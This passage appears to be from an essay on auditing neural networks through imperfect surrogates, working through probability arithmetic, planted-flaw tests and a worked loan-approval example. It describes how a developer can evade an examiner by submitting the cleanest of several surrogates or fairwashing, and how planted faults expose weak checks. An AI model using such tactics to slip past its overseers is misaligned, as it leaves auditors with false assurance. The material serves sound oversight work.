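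Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two earlier experiments and found that the benefit of explanations varied by task. Highlighting influential words made people 10 percentage points more accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but highlighting random words also raised accuracy by 7 points. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues also ran a small audit in which a language model, standing in for a person, judged whether a network's training data had included toxic comments. Showing it the most important sparse autoencoder feature didn't help, but showing it the top five raised accuracy by 4 points. The top three features held nearly all the information an ideal reasoner could have used, so the language model left much of that information unused.

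An imperfect surrogate can help an overseer decide which cases should get a better test when there aren't enough of those tests for every case. In *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, Bouttell and Hawkins (2021) modelled the use of rapid COVID-19 tests to decide who got a laboratory test. In their model, triage increased the number of cases found when laboratory capacity was limited, especially if the rapid test gave few false positives.

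The same arithmetic applies to an agency that can fully test only 20 of 100 networks. If it picks them at random, it will test about 4 flawed networks and catch 3.2. If it picks from the 22 with alarms, it will test nearly 13 flawed networks and catch about 10. Even if *s* were only 0.1, it would equal *a*, so the alarms would be uninformative and the agency would do no worse than by picking at random. That would no longer be guaranteed if the agency approved untested networks because their surrogates looked clean.

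### Conditions for use

A surrogate can reveal a flaw only if it can represent that flaw, so an overseer should start with the question and then choose the surrogate. The question also determines which kind of fidelity matters, since Chlenski and colleagues found that models can give the same answers for different reasons. For questions about internal processing, Barez and colleagues leave to future work a theoretical limit on how far a proxy can differ from the original.

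*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers language models that may leak secrets. It distinguishes between finding one leak, bounding how often leaks occur, and certifying that leaks stay within a limit on every permitted prompt. A surrogate can help someone find a first leak, and a measured fidelity gap can help bound the rate of a common event, but neither shows that something never happens.

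The fidelity score has to come from the inputs the question is about, and Burger notes that these may differ from the inputs used to fit the surrogate.

The overseer also needs to be able to query the network. Otherwise, confidence in an alarm stays at 64 percent no matter how long people argue about it, as they have about COMPAS. A surrogate may still justify demanding access to the network, but it shouldn't be used to settle a dispute about the network.

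It also matters who built the surrogate. Suppose a bank fits five surrogates to a flawed network and submits the cleanest. If each has an independent 70 percent chance of showing the flaw, all five will show it only 17 percent of the time, so the bank can usually find a clean one. Seeing a clean surrogate therefore lowers the examiner's probability that the network is flawed from 20 percent to only about 17 percent, rather than the 8 percent it would reach if the bank had fitted just one. If the examiner saw all five, at least one would show the flaw 99.8 percent of the time, though 41 percent of sound networks would also raise an alarm. Real surrogates of one network tend to share blind spots, so both effects are usually smaller than these figures suggest.

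A bank can also fairwash by directly seeking a surrogate that looks clean. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that no known check rules this out completely. Large differences in fidelity between groups are a warning sign, but any imperfect surrogate will have some differences. The simplest protection is for the overseer to build the surrogate.

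The overseer should decide beforehand how a clean result will affect the remaining tests. A clean result can justify reordering them, but it shouldn't lead the overseer to cancel any without evidence that the surrogate would have shown the flaw. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), an audit of models that process sequences, applies a similar rule. It accepts a clean result only if the same test detects faults deliberately injected into the same loaded copy of the model. Without that check, it would have reported three false clean results for copies that weren't working properly.

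Fidelity is a poor substitute for such a check. Ma and Zhao fitted 432 surrogates and compared each one's scores with its performance in a design search. Scores on a test that imitated the search had a rank correlation of at least 0.80 with that performance, while the correlation for R-squared was as low as 0.33. For oversight, the closest equivalent is to plant flaws and count how many the surrogate reveals.

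A proven limit on the surrogate's error across all inputs would also justify relying on it. *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026) uses such a limit, and carries a result over from the surrogate only if the result's safety margin is at least as large as the surrogate's greatest possible error. Few surrogates of neural networks come with a limit of this kind.

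### One approval decision

Suppose an examiner, facing the same costs as before, has to decide whether the bank may use its loan network. The examiner is looking for two kinds of unfair treatment. Broad flaws affect at least a fifth of applicants, and narrow flaws affect about 2 percent. Experience with similar networks suggests a one-in-five chance of each.

Before looking at any surrogate, the examiner lists the ordinary tests. These involve changing each of the 40 fields in 1,000 real applications and recording which decisions change. The examiner expects them to catch 80 percent of flaws of either kind. Listing the tests first makes the examiner less likely to be distracted from them by the surrogate.

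The examiner then fits the five rules without the bank's help. Their fidelity is 94 percent overall but only 60 percent for self-employed applicants, so the examiner draws no conclusions about that group from the rules and adds a separate test for it.

To estimate *s*, the examiner plants 20 broad flaws and 20 narrow ones in copies of the network and fits five rules to each copy. A colleague who doesn't know what the flaws are reads the rules and spots 14 of the broad flaws and 2 of the narrow ones. That puts *s* at about 0.7 for broad flaws and 0.1 for narrow. With only 20 broad flaws, the true value of *s* for them could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.85, so a clean result could leave a 4 to 13 percent probability of a broad flaw. Real flaws may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

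In the rules for the bank's actual network, rule 4 looks unfair to people who change jobs. The examiner changes only the job tenure in 1,000 applications, and no decision changes. The examiner infers that job tenure in rule 4 is a proxy for another field, tests fields that correlate with it, and finds that the age of the applicant's bank account does affect decisions. The bank now has to justify using account age. Rule 4 raised a false alarm about job tenure but helped the examiner find the effect of account age, which field-by-field tests would eventually have revealed anyway.

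Nothing else in the rules looks wrong. The probability of a broad flaw is 8 percent, below the 13 percent threshold, so the examiner might stop here if broad flaws were the only concern. But the probability of a narrow flaw is still 20 percent, so the examiner runs every test on the list. One test tries each of the 1,000 applications with all 50 of the bank's postcodes. The network refuses about 30 percent of applications under 49 of the postcodes and 96 percent under the remaining one, so the examiner denies approval.

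The bank retrains the network. The old rules and the old estimates of *s* describe the previous network, and Ma and Zhao likewise argue that permission to rely on a surrogate should lapse after retraining. The examiner fits new rules, plants new flaws, gets similar values of *s* and repeats the tests. This time the bank has a good reason for every effect the examiner finds.

Assume again that the chance of each kind of flaw starts at one in five, and that the rules and the tests miss flaws independently. With both the rules and the tests, the chance that the network still has at least one flaw is about 6 percent. It would be about 9 percent with the tests alone, which is also low enough for approval, and about 24 percent with the rules alone. The examiner approves the network for applicants like those in the tests.
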